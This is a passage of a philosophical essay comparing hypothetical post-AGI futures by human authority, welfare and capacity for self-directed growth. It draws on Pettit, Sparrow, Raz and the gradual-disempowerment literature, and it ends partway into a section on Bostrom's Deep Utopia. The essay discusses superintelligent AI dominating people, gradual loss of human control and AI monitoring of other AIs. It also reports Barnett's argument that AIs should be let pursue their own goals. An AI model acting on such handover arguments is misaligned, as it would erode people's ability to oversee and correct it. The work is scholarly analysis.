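# Judging Post-AGI Futures by Human Capacity for Self-Directed Growth

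## The question and four ways to judge a future

A post-AGI future is a possible state of the world after people have built artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, including developing further technology, without human help. Some of these futures, such as those in which humans go extinct, are plainly bad. Those in which humanity survives are harder to compare. One could rank them by whether people are still in charge, how well people's lives go, or whether people run their own lives. A less familiar standard is whether people can keep expanding their own minds and powers without a limit set by someone stronger.

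### AGI and superintelligence

Definitions of AGI vary. *AGI*, an overview by the AI evaluation research group METR, gives the common definition of AGI as a hypothetical system at or above human level on the great majority of cognitive tasks. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, set the threshold at the median human and add that the first system to reach it will already be superhuman at many things. Vladimir Nesov, in the essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, counts an AI as AGI if it can advance technology without bound and without essential human input. The definition above draws on his, because people's place in the world becomes an open question once progress stops depending on them.

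Superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds the best human minds in almost every domain. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent" machine would be the last invention people needed to make. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took it up in a 2014 book, and *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) criticizes writers for using the terms interchangeably ever since. Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence more strictly than Good did. It must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and it must finish sooner.

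These ideas were speculative for decades, but by late 2026 they no longer feel remote. *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) points out that AI went from chatbots in 2024 to a 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35 to 65% chance that AIs better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

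Far less work exists on what a good result would look like. Genewein and colleagues call the place of thriving humans in a world of advanced AIs an important and difficult question, but leave it outside their scope. Cave (2026) argues in *Principles for a New Utopianism* that averting disaster is not enough, and that if AGI is going to transform society, people have to decide which transformations they want. In *Handing over humanity*, the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) reports that she moved to San Francisco in the autumn of 2026 expecting people who took such large risks to have a clear picture of the future they were taking them for, but did not find one.

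### Criterion, forecast and policy

A criterion is a standard for what makes an outcome good, a forecast is an estimate of what will happen, and a policy is a course of action. People arguing about AI frequently switch between the three, often within a paragraph.

*Possible Futures* (Borretti, 2026) is almost entirely about what may happen. Borretti draws a branching map whose forks are questions such as whether AI becomes massively better than humans at almost everything, whether it takes on human values, and how many superintelligences there are. A reader could accept every fork and still not know which of the surviving worlds to hope for, though a label like "Misuse Doom" suggests some of his preferences.

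Teslo's essay shows that people can expect a future without approving of it. An employee of a large AI lab told her that he saw no alternative to rule by an AI, which he hoped would be benevolent, but that he would prefer a different outcome. She also quotes the essayist Scott Alexander, who wants much the same future, provided people have first satisfied themselves that the AI is fully aligned, meaning that it has the right values. He would then prefer to let the godlike AI choose its own direction for humanity.

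People can support the same policy for different reasons. Lifland and colleagues follow their forecast with a call to pause or slow frontier AI development because, they argue, companies are not on track to make the coming systems safe. Nesov also favours a long pause, but much of his case concerns how little of the universe's matter and energy would be left to humanity if AIs reached them first. According to *Pathways to AGI* (2026), the campaigners behind the "Statement on Superintelligence" of late 2025 moved from asking for a pause to asking for a prohibition. None of these demands settles what would make a world with superintelligence go well.

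People can also dislike an outcome without having a plan to avoid it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, writes that most AI companies know how unwelcome it would be to let AIs take charge, but have nothing better to offer. He considers every alternative he knows of at least as bad, except not building superintelligence at all. He may be right, and that would matter a great deal for policy, but it would not make rule by AIs a better outcome. Similarly, being hard to reach does not make a future worse to live in.

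### The four criteria

Authority is people's standing and actual power to make the final, binding decisions about their world, including decisions over AIs. A parliament whose laws the AIs could ignore would have only the standing. The November 2026 dispute over "handover" was about authority. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that executives elsewhere were resisting a view common inside the AI company Anthropic, that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, distinguishes between machines that govern people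 and machines that merely do more of the work and analysis. People can delegate a great deal and still keep authority. For example, a government could let AIs draft every budget without losing any authority, so long as people could reject a draft and enforce the rejection.

Welfare is how well a life goes for the person living it. Philosophers disagree about whether it consists of pleasure, getting what one wants, or a list of goods such as friendship and knowledge, but on any of these views a life can go well under someone else's rule. Nesov argues that a mature superintelligence with even slight regard for humanity could give people an excellent quality of life using a trivial share of its resources, because matter is the scarce resource for such a mind and comfortable human lives use hardly any. The argument depends on that regard, which nobody can yet guarantee.

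Autonomy means running one's own life by one's own judgement, with adequate options and without manipulation. It concerns a person's own life, whereas authority concerns the shared world. An immigrant who cannot vote in a liberal country may have plenty of autonomy but almost no authority. A citizen who can vote may have very little autonomy if the majority decides whom she marries and what she reads. Nesov thinks autonomy could survive even if a superintelligence shaped the whole world. He observes that people obey the laws of physics exactly, yet physics does not coerce anyone's will. The analogy is imperfect because a superintelligence, unlike physics, might have plans for people.

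Self-directed growth is enlarging one's own mental, emotional and physical powers by one's own choice, in one's own direction and at one's own pace. An AI that turned everyone into a brilliant physicist overnight would enlarge their powers, but they would not have directed the growth. As a criterion for judging a future, self-directed growth concerns a capability, which is a real opportunity to do or be something, whether or not the person takes it. Someone who could multiply her memory tenfold but chooses to keep bees instead has lost nothing by this standard. A growth ceiling would count against a future. This is a lasting limit on how far people can enlarge their powers that comes from another agent's decisions and not from nature alone. A law against minds above a certain size would be a growth ceiling, while the speed of light is not one, even though it restricts every possible mind.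 Without a ceiling, some people might eventually become what Bostrom calls posthuman, with at least one central capacity far beyond any that present humans can reach without new technology.

A person can decide without growing, or grow without deciding much, though the two tend to go together in adult life and are easy to confuse. A girl with a good guardian does not choose where the family lives or whether she goes to school, and the guardian can overrule her on nearly anything. She still grows enormously as she learns to speak, read, argue and control her temper, and she may follow her own curiosity much of the time. An absolute ruler who inherits the throne at twenty can have the final say on everything for fifty years and still understand no more, and feel no more deeply, than he did on his first day.

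Neither the child nor the ruler is a close analogy for people living with superintelligent AIs. A child's subordination normally ends, largely because she has grown, whereas an AI guardian might stay in charge permanently. The ruler had the opportunity to grow but never did. The two cases show only that having final control is different from growing, so evidence that a future contains one is not by itself evidence that it contains the other.

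### The four test futures

Applying all the criteria to the same four futures helps show what each one favours. The futures below are hypothetical examples, not forecasts, and they need not be equally likely. In each, superintelligent AI exists, humanity survives, and the arrangement lasts.

In Oversight, AIs may do most of the thinking, but human institutions hold the final say over all of them and forbid radical enhancement forever. People still learn and train as they do now, but nobody may remake a human mind into something of another order. The supervisory half of this world has advocates, including the computer scientist Boaz Barak. In Mowshowitz's summary, Barak wants people to stay in control by using AIs to monitor other AIs and to keep the misaligned ones too weak to endanger the world. His position does not imply the ban on enhancement, which is added here for the sake of the test.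 Although humans impose the ban, each individual, including everyone born later, is bound by a decision that other people made.

Care is a world in which AIs govern. Lives are long, happy and varied, but nobody may exceed roughly the best present human ability. Over several centuries, a person could become as good a mathematician as the best alive today, and then as good a cellist, but no better at either. Care comes close to the optimistic version of handover that troubles Teslo, in which people become "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation they no longer steer. Teslo's description doesn't include a cap on ability. Care includes one because a world could provide everything else and still limit ability, and the criteria should be tested on such a case.

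In Open growth, AIs keep the peace, and anyone may enlarge their mind without a set limit. The AIs make the final decisions about violence and other threats to general safety. Otherwise, they do not decide how large a mind becomes or what it is like. A woman might spend a thousand years acquiring new senses and a memory the size of a library, while her brother remains as he was born, and no authority objects to either choice. People in this world did not write the rules of the peace and cannot repeal them.

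Small share has no prohibitions, but humanity holds a tiny fixed portion of resources and AIs hold the rest. People are free to live as they please and to enlarge themselves as far as their portion allows. Thinking takes matter and energy, and a given amount of matter can support only so much computation, so a mind that keeps expanding will eventually use up what it has. The model for this world is what Nesov calls permanent disempowerment, in which humanity survives, perhaps in comfort, but never gets more than a small share of the resources that AIs command. He expects quality of life there to be high, but he thinks the shortage of resources would prevent people from ever growing to the level of the strongest AIs.

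The definitions allow for both authority and growth. Humanity could keep the final say over its AIs and also let people enlarge their minds, which might make its authority more secure. Elon Musk seems to see growth as a way to keep authority. Mowshowitz quotes Mills's report that Musk expects people to become "like pet Labradors" beside a superintelligence, and that he has also backed technology to amplify the human brain with machine computation so that people keep an advantage. Growth may also depend on authority, since people without authority can grow only as long as those in power allow it.

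A world with both human authority and unlimited growth would be a poor test because almost everyone would like it, and we couldn't tell whether they valued the authority, the growth, or only the comfort that came with them. The test futures therefore deliberately separate the two. Oversight keeps human authority but rules out radical growth, while Open growth leaves growth unlimited but does not give humans the final say over the peace. Anyone who prefers one of these worlds has to give a reason other than that it has everything.

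## Authority: whether people keep the final say

### Three things people call control

People who want humans to "stay in control" of AI can mean at least three things. They might want humans to tell AIs what to do. They might want humans to hold a veto, so that AIs plan and act but people can stop them. Or they might only want humans to be free of anyone's unchecked power, whoever is in charge.

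A person can have both command and veto and still be in someone else's power. A taxi passenger tells the driver where to go and can ask him to stop whenever she likes, but on an empty road at night he could still lock the doors and drive anywhere. The police and the licensing office protect her from this, but she doesn't command them. A hermit alone on an island has neither command nor veto, but nobody has power over him.

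A veto is the most realistic form of control over machines that outthink people, since nobody can direct each step of work they don't understand. But a veto does little good unless people can tell what to reject and can reject it without serious harm. If AIs ran the power stations and the food supply, and no human remembered how to, voters would still have the right to switch the AIs off, but doing so might starve a city.

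### Human control as a stated goal

In November 2026 the US and Chinese governments both endorsed human control of AI, though in different terms. Meeting Donald Trump in Shenzhen on November 19, Xi Jinping called on both countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a narrower agreement that neither government should start a large military operation "without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

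Being involved in a decision can fall well short of having a veto over it, as when an officer has thirty seconds to approve a strike plan he cannot check. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Xi's wording covers all AI, not only weapons, but it doesn't specify which humans would be in control. Control by a handful of executives would also be human control, and Lazar (2024) notes in *Automatic Authorities* that AI has advanced alongside the rise of some of history's most powerful corporations and a diminished state. At the same talks, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

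Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, goes much further in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He argues that nobody should build an AI that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once, because people could not control it. He wants governments to limit the computing power used to train and run AI models, and to make developers liable for the harm their systems do. Companies would build powerful tools instead. For example, a program that only predicts the shapes of proteins, even if it does so better than any biologist, leaves people to decide what to do with the predictions.

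Aguirre's plan would let people keep all three forms of control by never creating a superintelligence that could compete for them. It leaves open how much people would lose if a superintelligence did exist and treated them well. Republican political philosophy, which is unrelated to the American party, offers an answer.

### Pettit on domination

The philosopher Philip Pettit has spent three decades reviving an idea from ancient Rome, where a slave counted as unfree no matter how much the master let him do. Pettit calls the slave's condition domination. In his standard definition, one agent dominates another to the extent that it has the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain choices the other is in a position to make.

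Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, defines the terms. To interfere is to remove one of a person's options, replace it with a different one (for instance by attaching a penalty), misrepresent it, or credibly threaten to do any of these. "Arbitrary" means unchecked and does not imply malice. The choices that matter most are the basic liberties, such as speaking, associating with others, moving house and managing one's own affairs. Pettit gives the example of an employer who could fire a worker for her political opinions but lets her say what she likes at election time, so that she speaks freely only with his permission.

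Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, argues that a power to interfere can limit people's freedom even if nobody uses it. He builds on Isaiah Berlin, who compared options to doors and held that a free person needs all of them open, including those she doesn't want to go through. Otherwise, a prisoner could free himself by learning to like prison. Pettit adds a doorkeeper who can shut any of the open doors at will, so anyone who walks through does so only with the doorkeeper's permission. IEET's *Freedom* sets out a related argument of Pettit's. If the absence of interference were enough for freedom, people could become free by flattering whoever was inclined to interfere with them, which seems absurd.

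Nobody can be invulnerable, so Pettit needs a standard for how much protection is enough. Under his eyeball test, people are secure enough when they can look one another in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to each other because of the other's power to interfere. What matters is whether they have such a reason, whether or not they feel afraid, so a defiant slave fails the test even if he fears no one.

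### Sparrow's argument about pets

In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said of computers that had taken control, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, uses Pettit's theory to argue that people should not want even this lucky outcome. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are free only if nobody has the power to interfere in their choices at will.
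2. A superintelligence would have that power, because it could outwit any human attempt to limit it.
3. Making the AI friendly changes what it wants to do, and leaves what it can do as it was.
4. Therefore people living under a friendly superintelligence would be unfree, like the pets of a kind owner.

He concludes that anyone who thinks superintelligence is a real prospect has strong reason to halt the research that might produce it.

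Sparrow argues that people wouldn't be free under a friendly AI even if it consulted them and carried out their wishes, acting as an executive rather than a legislature. Power is compatible with freedom only if people can check it when its holder fails to convince them. The ultimate check on a government is that citizens can overthrow it, but nobody could overthrow a superintelligence. He adds that people would have every incentive to pander to it, much as dogs and cats work to please those who feed them.

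The most disputed premise is that the mere ability to interfere with people makes them unfree. The philosopher Niko Kolodny objects that this makes domination inescapable, since nearly everyone has neighbours who could band together and overpower them. Pettit replies that an agent dominates you only if it already exists, can interfere with you now and knows that it can, so a group that might one day form doesn't dominate you. This is a good reply to Kolodny, but the friendly superintelligence would still count as dominating people, since it would already exist and would presumably know its own strength.

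Having many AIs may help people keep the final say. If no AI could overpower humanity alone, and each expected the others to resist if it tried, people would be at risk of domination but not yet dominated. If each AI knew that the rest would back it, the AIs as a group would dominate people. Pettit thinks hostile racist customers in a café dominate a stranger in this way when each knows the others would support him in telling the stranger to get out.

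*Does a Mugger Dominate?* argues that defining domination as the capacity to interfere is either far too broad to capture domination as a social reality, or amounts to a concern with interference itself. A mugger in an alley can interfere at will, but he seems unlike a slave owner, whose power rests on law and custom and lasts for years. Pettit is willing to say that the mugger dominates too. Sparrow's argument doesn't depend on who is right, because an AI that governed permanently would be far closer to the slave owner.

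A more serious doubt is whether unused power is bad apart from the chance that someone will use it. Pettit thinks it is. On his view, a person under another's power can object to both the probability of interference and the power itself, and the second objection remains however small the probability becomes. His best case is the slave with a kind master. But as the philosopher Jake Zuehl remarks, in a line Pettit quotes, the wrongness of slavery is "heavily overdetermined". A kind master can change his mind, or die and leave his slaves to a cruel son, and in the meantime their legal status is a daily insult. Without those risks and insults, much of the horror would be gone. Some of it may remain, but we can't tell how much from this example.

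Kolodny thinks the wrong in being ruled is being ranked beneath another person. He applies this only to natural persons, and thinks it makes no sense to call someone inferior to a collective body. His objection might therefore not apply to rule by an AI at all. Some readers will take this as a reason to doubt his account, and others as a reason to worry less about AI.

Sparrow is probably right that people under a friendly superintelligence would lack a kind of freedom, but his argument doesn't establish how bad that would be. He allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, though he insists on seeing the prospect as "threat rather than promise".

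### An AI that could never want to harm people

Some researchers hope to build an AI that is guaranteed never to turn against people. Sparrow admits that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits. He argues that an AI that will never want to harm people still dominates them, because it could harm them if it wanted to. People would be free only if the AI's design made it impossible for it to want to harm them. He doubts that such a machine would count as a genuine agent, or that people could impose such a limit on a superintelligence. A fixed idea of human interests might also turn out to be wrong, and nobody could then correct it.

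It's hard to say whether this AI would dominate people. Republicans cannot accept good character as a sufficient check on power, because then the slave of an incorruptibly kind master would count as free. The check has to come from outside the will of the powerful. A design that engineers fixed in advance does come from outside in one sense, since the AI neither chose it nor can alter it. But the people living under it couldn't alter it either. They would resemble citizens whose founders wrote a constitution that nobody can amend, which prevents the government from abusing them but also prevents them from changing how it governs. Such an AI arguably wouldn't dominate anyone, but people would still lack authority, because escaping another's unchecked power doesn't give them the final say.

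### Whether a wiser AI would have a right to be obeyed

Pettit and Sparrow ask what power an AI would have. In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz instead asks when it could be justified to subject one's will to another's. By "authority" he means a right to be obeyed, which an AI might in principle have.

Under Joseph Raz's service conception of authority, a directive is legitimate if the person who receives it would act better on the reasons she already has by following it than by relying on her own judgement. *The Service Conception* calls this the normal justification thesis. For example, a novice diver already has good reason to avoid decompression sickness, but she doesn't know how fast it is safe to surface. The dive leader does, so she does well to obey him on that subject. His expertise doesn't give him the right to make unrelated decisions for her, such as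 where she goes on holiday.

Raz adds two restrictions. Getting the right answer on the matter must be more important than deciding for oneself. People must also be able to know that the authority is legitimate. In *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, Placani takes knowing this to mean forming reliable beliefs about it, and criticises Raz's account for requiring it.

By the main test, a wiser AI would have a right to be obeyed about many things, from drug doses to flood defences. It would have no such right over whom people marry or what they worship, because deciding for oneself is much of the point of those choices, an idea Raz develops in his work on autonomy. The need for knowledge limits the right further, because people must be able to check the AI's judgment. They could check its record on floods by counting deaths, but they could hardly check whether it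 was right about how humanity should spend the next ten thousand years, and its superior wisdom makes checking harder.

Critics think the main test counts too many authorities as legitimate. *The Limits of Razian Authority* reports Scott Hershovitz's objection that the test fails to deny legitimacy to rational and expert dictators, and considers it stronger than the complaint that Raz sets no limits on what an authority may command. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that the test does not capture what makes a democratic authority legitimate. This seems right. Voters who lose an election may know better than the majority, but they still have some reason to accept the result because everyone had a say in it.

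People could also get most of the benefit of a wise AI by asking its advice while keeping the right to ignore it, as most people do with doctors. Binding orders are more useful than advice mainly when people have to act together or when one person's choice endangers others, as in an epidemic. They might also be needed to keep the peace in a world of very powerful minds. Raz's account therefore supports limited AI authority over particular subjects better than it supports general rule by AIs. Even within those limits, Sparrow would still call an AI's power domination if nobody could contest it, even if its orders were legitimate by Raz's test.

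### Losing power without a takeover

In the futures discussed so far, an AI rules over people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could also lose their authority without any AI trying to take it.

They begin by explaining why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people control them explicitly, such as by voting and choosing what to buy. A less obvious reason is that these systems need human labour and thought to work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US economic output, and pay for labour has stayed near 60% for over a century, so the economy consists mostly of people producing things for other people. States have needed taxpayers, soldiers and willing clerks, and even harmful ideologies have needed enough living followers to spread them.

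Once AIs do the work more cheaply, that dependence ends. A firm that insists on close human oversight loses to one that doesn't. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has little incentive to give its citizens a voice. People's economic and political losses also reinforce each other. Companies that gain from replacing workers can use their profits to influence laws and public opinion, and more favorable laws let them replace more workers. Kulveit and colleagues think this loss of influence could become effectively irreversible even if each AI does what its owner intends. Parliaments might keep meeting but have less and less power to enforce their decisions.

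The paper distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich in absolute terms, perhaps richer than ever, but their share of influence shrinks. The paper compares this to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and culture are in some ways more vibrant than ever but who remain marginal within modern states. In absolute disempowerment, AIs outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet basic needs.

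This argument is about incentives, and no one has yet measured how fast the process would run or whether people would stop it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose their power. Mass unemployment might instead bring strikes, riots and new laws long before voters became irrelevant. Kulveit and colleagues expect resistance to be difficult because the institutions people would use to resist would be weakening at the same time.

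### Barnett's reply

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett accepts much of the forecast but doubts that the outcome is bad. In a comment on Kulveit's (2025) forum post *Gradual Disempowerment*, he compares humanity to the aristocracy during the industrial revolution. Aristocrats lost influence as a class but did not necessarily become worse off as individuals, and most other people gained. AIs' interests may also count. If so, he argues, people should let AIs pursue their own goals peacefully and lawfully, as parents let grown children do.

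In an April 2024 comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Barnett complains that the word "disempowerment" covers very different worlds. In one, people receive less than 1% of the world's income but live very well, and in another they are oppressed. To explain how people could live well without useful work, he points to retirees, who live on savings, investments and pensions. He suggests that people could own land and shares and trade with AIs. He answers the worry that AIs would take everything people own by noting that law already protects each of us, even though we are individually helpless against the rest of society combined.

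Other commenters asked why superintelligent AIs would obey such laws, and noted that chimpanzees could not have kept humans out of their forests by passing laws. They also suspected that AIs would manage capital better than people and end up owning nearly all of it. The legal analogy is weak for a related reason. The law protects an individual from society partly because everyone else is about as vulnerable as she is and wants the same protection. AIs might want secure property rights among themselves, but they could have them without extending them to people.

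The comparison with aristocrats has a similar gap. A duke who lost his privileges became an ordinary citizen, with the same courts and eventually the same vote as everyone else, whereas people would not be the equals of superintelligences. Barnett notes elsewhere that some aristocrats became industrialists, and suggests that people might likewise upload their minds to computers and join the AIs. That would make the comparison much closer, but people could do this only if no ceiling on their growth kept them out.

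*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that handing decisions to an aligned AI could be very good, since humans are often selfish and incompetent, and could even increase people's effective control over their situation. Similarly, a client can get more of what she wants by letting a good lawyer write her contract, but she can still dismiss the lawyer. Barnett and this essay both make a fair case that people can benefit from giving up a good deal of power, but neither shows that it would be safe to give up the ability to reclaim it.

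### Is authority valuable in itself?

One reason to want authority is that it protects other things. David Duvenaud, a co-author of the gradual disempowerment paper, told Wiblin in an interview that Western states have treated their people well because they needed them. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. If protection is the only reason to want authority, people would lose nothing by giving it up in a world that protected them just as reliably by other means.

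One way to test whether authority has value of its own is to compare two imaginary towns with the same good schools, safe streets and fair laws. In one, the residents vote on how to run the town. In the other, a governor whom nobody can remove makes exactly the same decisions, and everyone knows he always will. Many people would rather live in the first town, where residents govern themselves as equals. That suggests authority has some value of its own, but the preference is probably modest, since few parents would choose the voting town if its children died twice as often.

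People routinely delegate authority without seeming to miss it, leaving interest rates to central bankers and landings to pilots. They usually want to be able to take it back, as would someone who valued authority mainly as protection. Kulveit and colleagues argue that losing the ability to direct resources toward chosen ends would be an enormous loss of human potential even if living standards never fell. This is a reason to value authority for what it makes possible, including projects nobody has thought of yet. Most of authority's value seems to lie in what it protects and enables, with a smaller part in having it for its own sake.

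The four test futures differ in which kinds of control people keep:

| Future | Do people give the orders? | Do people have a veto over AIs? | Are people free of AIs' unchecked power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Yes, on the final decisions | Yes | Yes |
| Care | No | No | No |
| Open growth | Over their own lives | No | Only if something outside the AIs' own will binds them |
| Small share | Within their portion | No | Only if the AIs hold one another in check |

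Oversight does best, although the permanent ban on enhancement complicates its score. If later generations could repeal the ban, each generation that keeps it is exercising its own authority. If they couldn't, people in the year 3000 would be bound by a decision made by people long dead, on a question that matters a great deal to some of them. Either way, a woman who wants a larger mind has only one vote among billions.

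Care does worst at leaving people the final say. Some of what its AIs do, such as running hospitals, might pass Raz's test, but the limit on human ability would be much harder to justify. A mathematician who longs to understand more than any human has does not act better on her own reasons by obeying a rule against it, unless her growth would endanger others.

Open growth and Small share are hard to rank because in both, people run their own affairs while AIs settle the larger questions. Someone who values authority mainly as protection would judge the two by how secure those arrangements are, and might put Open growth close to Oversight if its AIs really were incapable of abusing their power. Someone who values authority for its own sake could not, because even if everyone in Open growth were safe and brilliant, they would have no vote on the rules of the peace.

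## Welfare: how well lives go

Care ranked last on authority but might rank first on welfare. Its AIs give people long, happy and varied lives, much as the benevolent machines do in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels. Whether the limit on ability makes those lives worse depends on what welfare consists of.

Something contributes to welfare if it is good for a person in itself, not only as a means to something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* distinguishes this from other kinds of value. Giving to charity, for example, may be morally good without being good for the giver. The three standard theories of welfare lead to different judgments of Care.

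### Pleasure and the experience machine

According to hedonism, a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. The utilitarian Jeremy Bentham thought that the value of a pleasure depends mainly on how intense it is and how long it lasts. A hedonist like Bentham should rate Care highly. Its limit on ability harms people only if larger minds would enjoy life more. They might, since new senses and emotions could bring pleasures that nobody can feel today. But the AIs could make up for much of this loss by giving people longer lives or helping them enjoy ordinary things more.

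The idea that more time can make up for anything is also a weakness of the theory. Kraut (2024) discusses an oyster-like creature, which he names after the philosopher McTaggart, that feels no pain and only the mildest pleasure. If pleasures simply add up, after enough thousands of years the creature has had a better life than the luckiest human. Some hedonists accept this. John Stuart Mill held instead that some pleasures, such as reading Shakespeare, are better in kind than others. If he was right, posthuman pleasures might also be better in kind than human ones, and no amount of extra time enjoying human pleasures would make up for missing them.

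The best-known objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, from 1974. The machine would give you any experiences you liked for the rest of your life, such as writing a great novel, while you floated in a tank and believed it was all real. Hedonists have to say that plugging in would make your life go better. Most people recoil from the idea, and duty to others can't be the whole reason. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) suggests imagining that you are the last person alive, with no obligations to anyone. In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick explains that we want to do things, not just experience doing them. We also want to be a certain sort of person, but someone who has spent years in a tank is neither brave nor cowardly.

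Hedonists can reply that people get more pleasure when they care about things other than pleasure, since anyone who constantly tries to maximise her enjoyment can't lose herself in a book or a game. Our attachment to real achievement might then be a useful habit but poor evidence about what is good for us. This explains why people would dislike the experience machine even if hedonism were true, but it isn't a reason to believe hedonism.

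Unlike people in Nozick's experience machine, people in Care really play the cello and raise their children, so someone who would refuse to plug in could still live happily in Care. Only one of Nozick's reasons for refusing comes close to applying, which is that the machine would limit people to a man-made reality. People in Care live in the real world, but AIs decide how much of it they will ever be able to understand.

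### Satisfied desires and Conitzer's ants

The experience machine is one reason to prefer desire theories, on which a person's life goes better the more she gets what she wants. Someone who wants to write a novel doesn't get her wish from a machine that makes her think she has written one. But Derek Parfit imagined a free drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving every morning, which the next dose satisfies. If we simply added up satisfied desires, becoming addicted to this drug would count as making a life better. Better desire theories give priority to what people want for their lives as a whole.

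Even those desires can rest on ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a young orphan, raised in a monastery, who can stay a monk or leave to become a cook or a gardener. He has no conception of the other two lives, so he stays, though he might be better off outside. Informed desire theories address this problem by basing his welfare on what he would want if he knew all the relevant facts.

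If people in Care want nothing beyond human ability, then on a simple desire theory the limit doesn't make their lives worse. But it frustrates one of the central desires of the mathematician who longs to go further. The AIs could prevent such frustration by letting people grow, or by raising children who never want to. The second would be an extreme case of adaptive preferences, which are desires that shrink to fit what is available.

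The informed version is more promising. But it's unclear whether a human could ever be informed enough, because nobody in Care can try out a posthuman mind the way the monk could visit a kitchen.

The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer explores a similar gap in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* He supposes that ants could make humans serve them, and asks what success would look like by the ants' own concepts. He tells the story through fictional memoirs by the humans.

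In the first memoir, humans do only what ants understand. They build bridges and spear anteaters but never study disease, so they are helpless when colonies start dying. In the second, humans have more freedom and a drive to kill anteaters near ant colonies, so they breed anteaters to have more to kill. Other memoirs have different rules. Humans who may only give information can't explain a fungus to an ant. Humans who may act only in ways that ants would recognise can lead infected ants away from the colony but may not use an antifungal.

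Two of the memoirs resemble Care. In one, humans cover other planets with laboratories for keeping ants safe, but they treat the anthill as sacred and never change it. The ants never learn that other planets exist, though they might have liked to live there in slightly different anthills. In the other, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. The council accelerates some ants to nearly the speed of light so that they can watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, because ants that could understand such options would no longer be what they are now.

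The memoirs present a dilemma for any guardian of a limited being. If the guardian uses only the being's own concepts to serve it, it leaves out every good the being can't conceive of. If the guardian goes beyond those concepts, it has to rely on its own view of what is good for the being.

People may be less limited than ants, since language lets them learn things they could never have worked out alone. Conitzer considers whether people could, with a lot of effort and help, still contribute usefully to a superintelligence's decisions. He sees little reason to be confident that they could, noting that people still find quantum physics unintuitive after a century.

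He also assumes, for simplicity, that nobody enhances their own mind. In Care, the law forbids it. Without that law, an ant could enlarge its mind and see the new options for itself instead of leaving a council to guess. What it then wanted might differ from what was good for it before, but the choice would be its own.

### Whether growth belongs on the list

Objective list theories hold that some things make a person's life better even if the person neither enjoys nor wants them. The Happier Lives Institute gives success, friendship, knowledge, virtuous behaviour and health as classic examples. Critics call such lists elitist because they can imply that a contented person's life is going badly. One compromise counts an item only if the person enjoys or wants it.

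Care offers most of these goods in abundance. It even allows achievement, if that means succeeding at something one finds difficult, such as learning to play a Bach suite well. It rules out only feats beyond the best humans of today. That loss is smaller if an achievement's value depends on how hard the person worked than if it depends on how great the achievement is.

Development is more plausibly a good that the limit takes away. Some philosophers think that a life that starts badly and improves is better than one that starts well and declines, even if both contain the same total welfare. Perhaps getting better at things is valuable apart from the ability it produces. But Care would provide this good for a very long time, because someone who has mastered one subject can turn to the next and might not run out for thousands of years. The limit would hurt her sooner only if she preferred going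 deeper into one subject to taking up another.

Perfectionists explain the list by saying that its items perfect human nature. They could defend the limit as easily as growth. If living well means developing human capacities fully, the best mathematician alive has more or less done so in mathematics, and a mind of another order would be perfecting a different nature. A perfectionist who objects to Care has to argue that going beyond one's present limits is itself part of being human. People have extended their memories with writing for thousands of years, which gives this argument some support, but plenty of people feel no urge to go further.

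If development does belong on the list, growth is part of welfare, but the two criteria could still lead to different judgments. In most theories of welfare, one good can make up for another, so enough friendship and pleasure could outweigh a limit on growth. Welfare also depends on what actually happens in a life, so the beekeeper who never enlarges her memory gains no welfare from being free to do so, except perhaps some pleasure in knowing that she could.

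### Deep Utopia

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what people would live for if everything went right. In what he calls a solved world, people have developed superintelligence safely and used it well, and no practical task requires human effort. Technology there can also reshape human nature.

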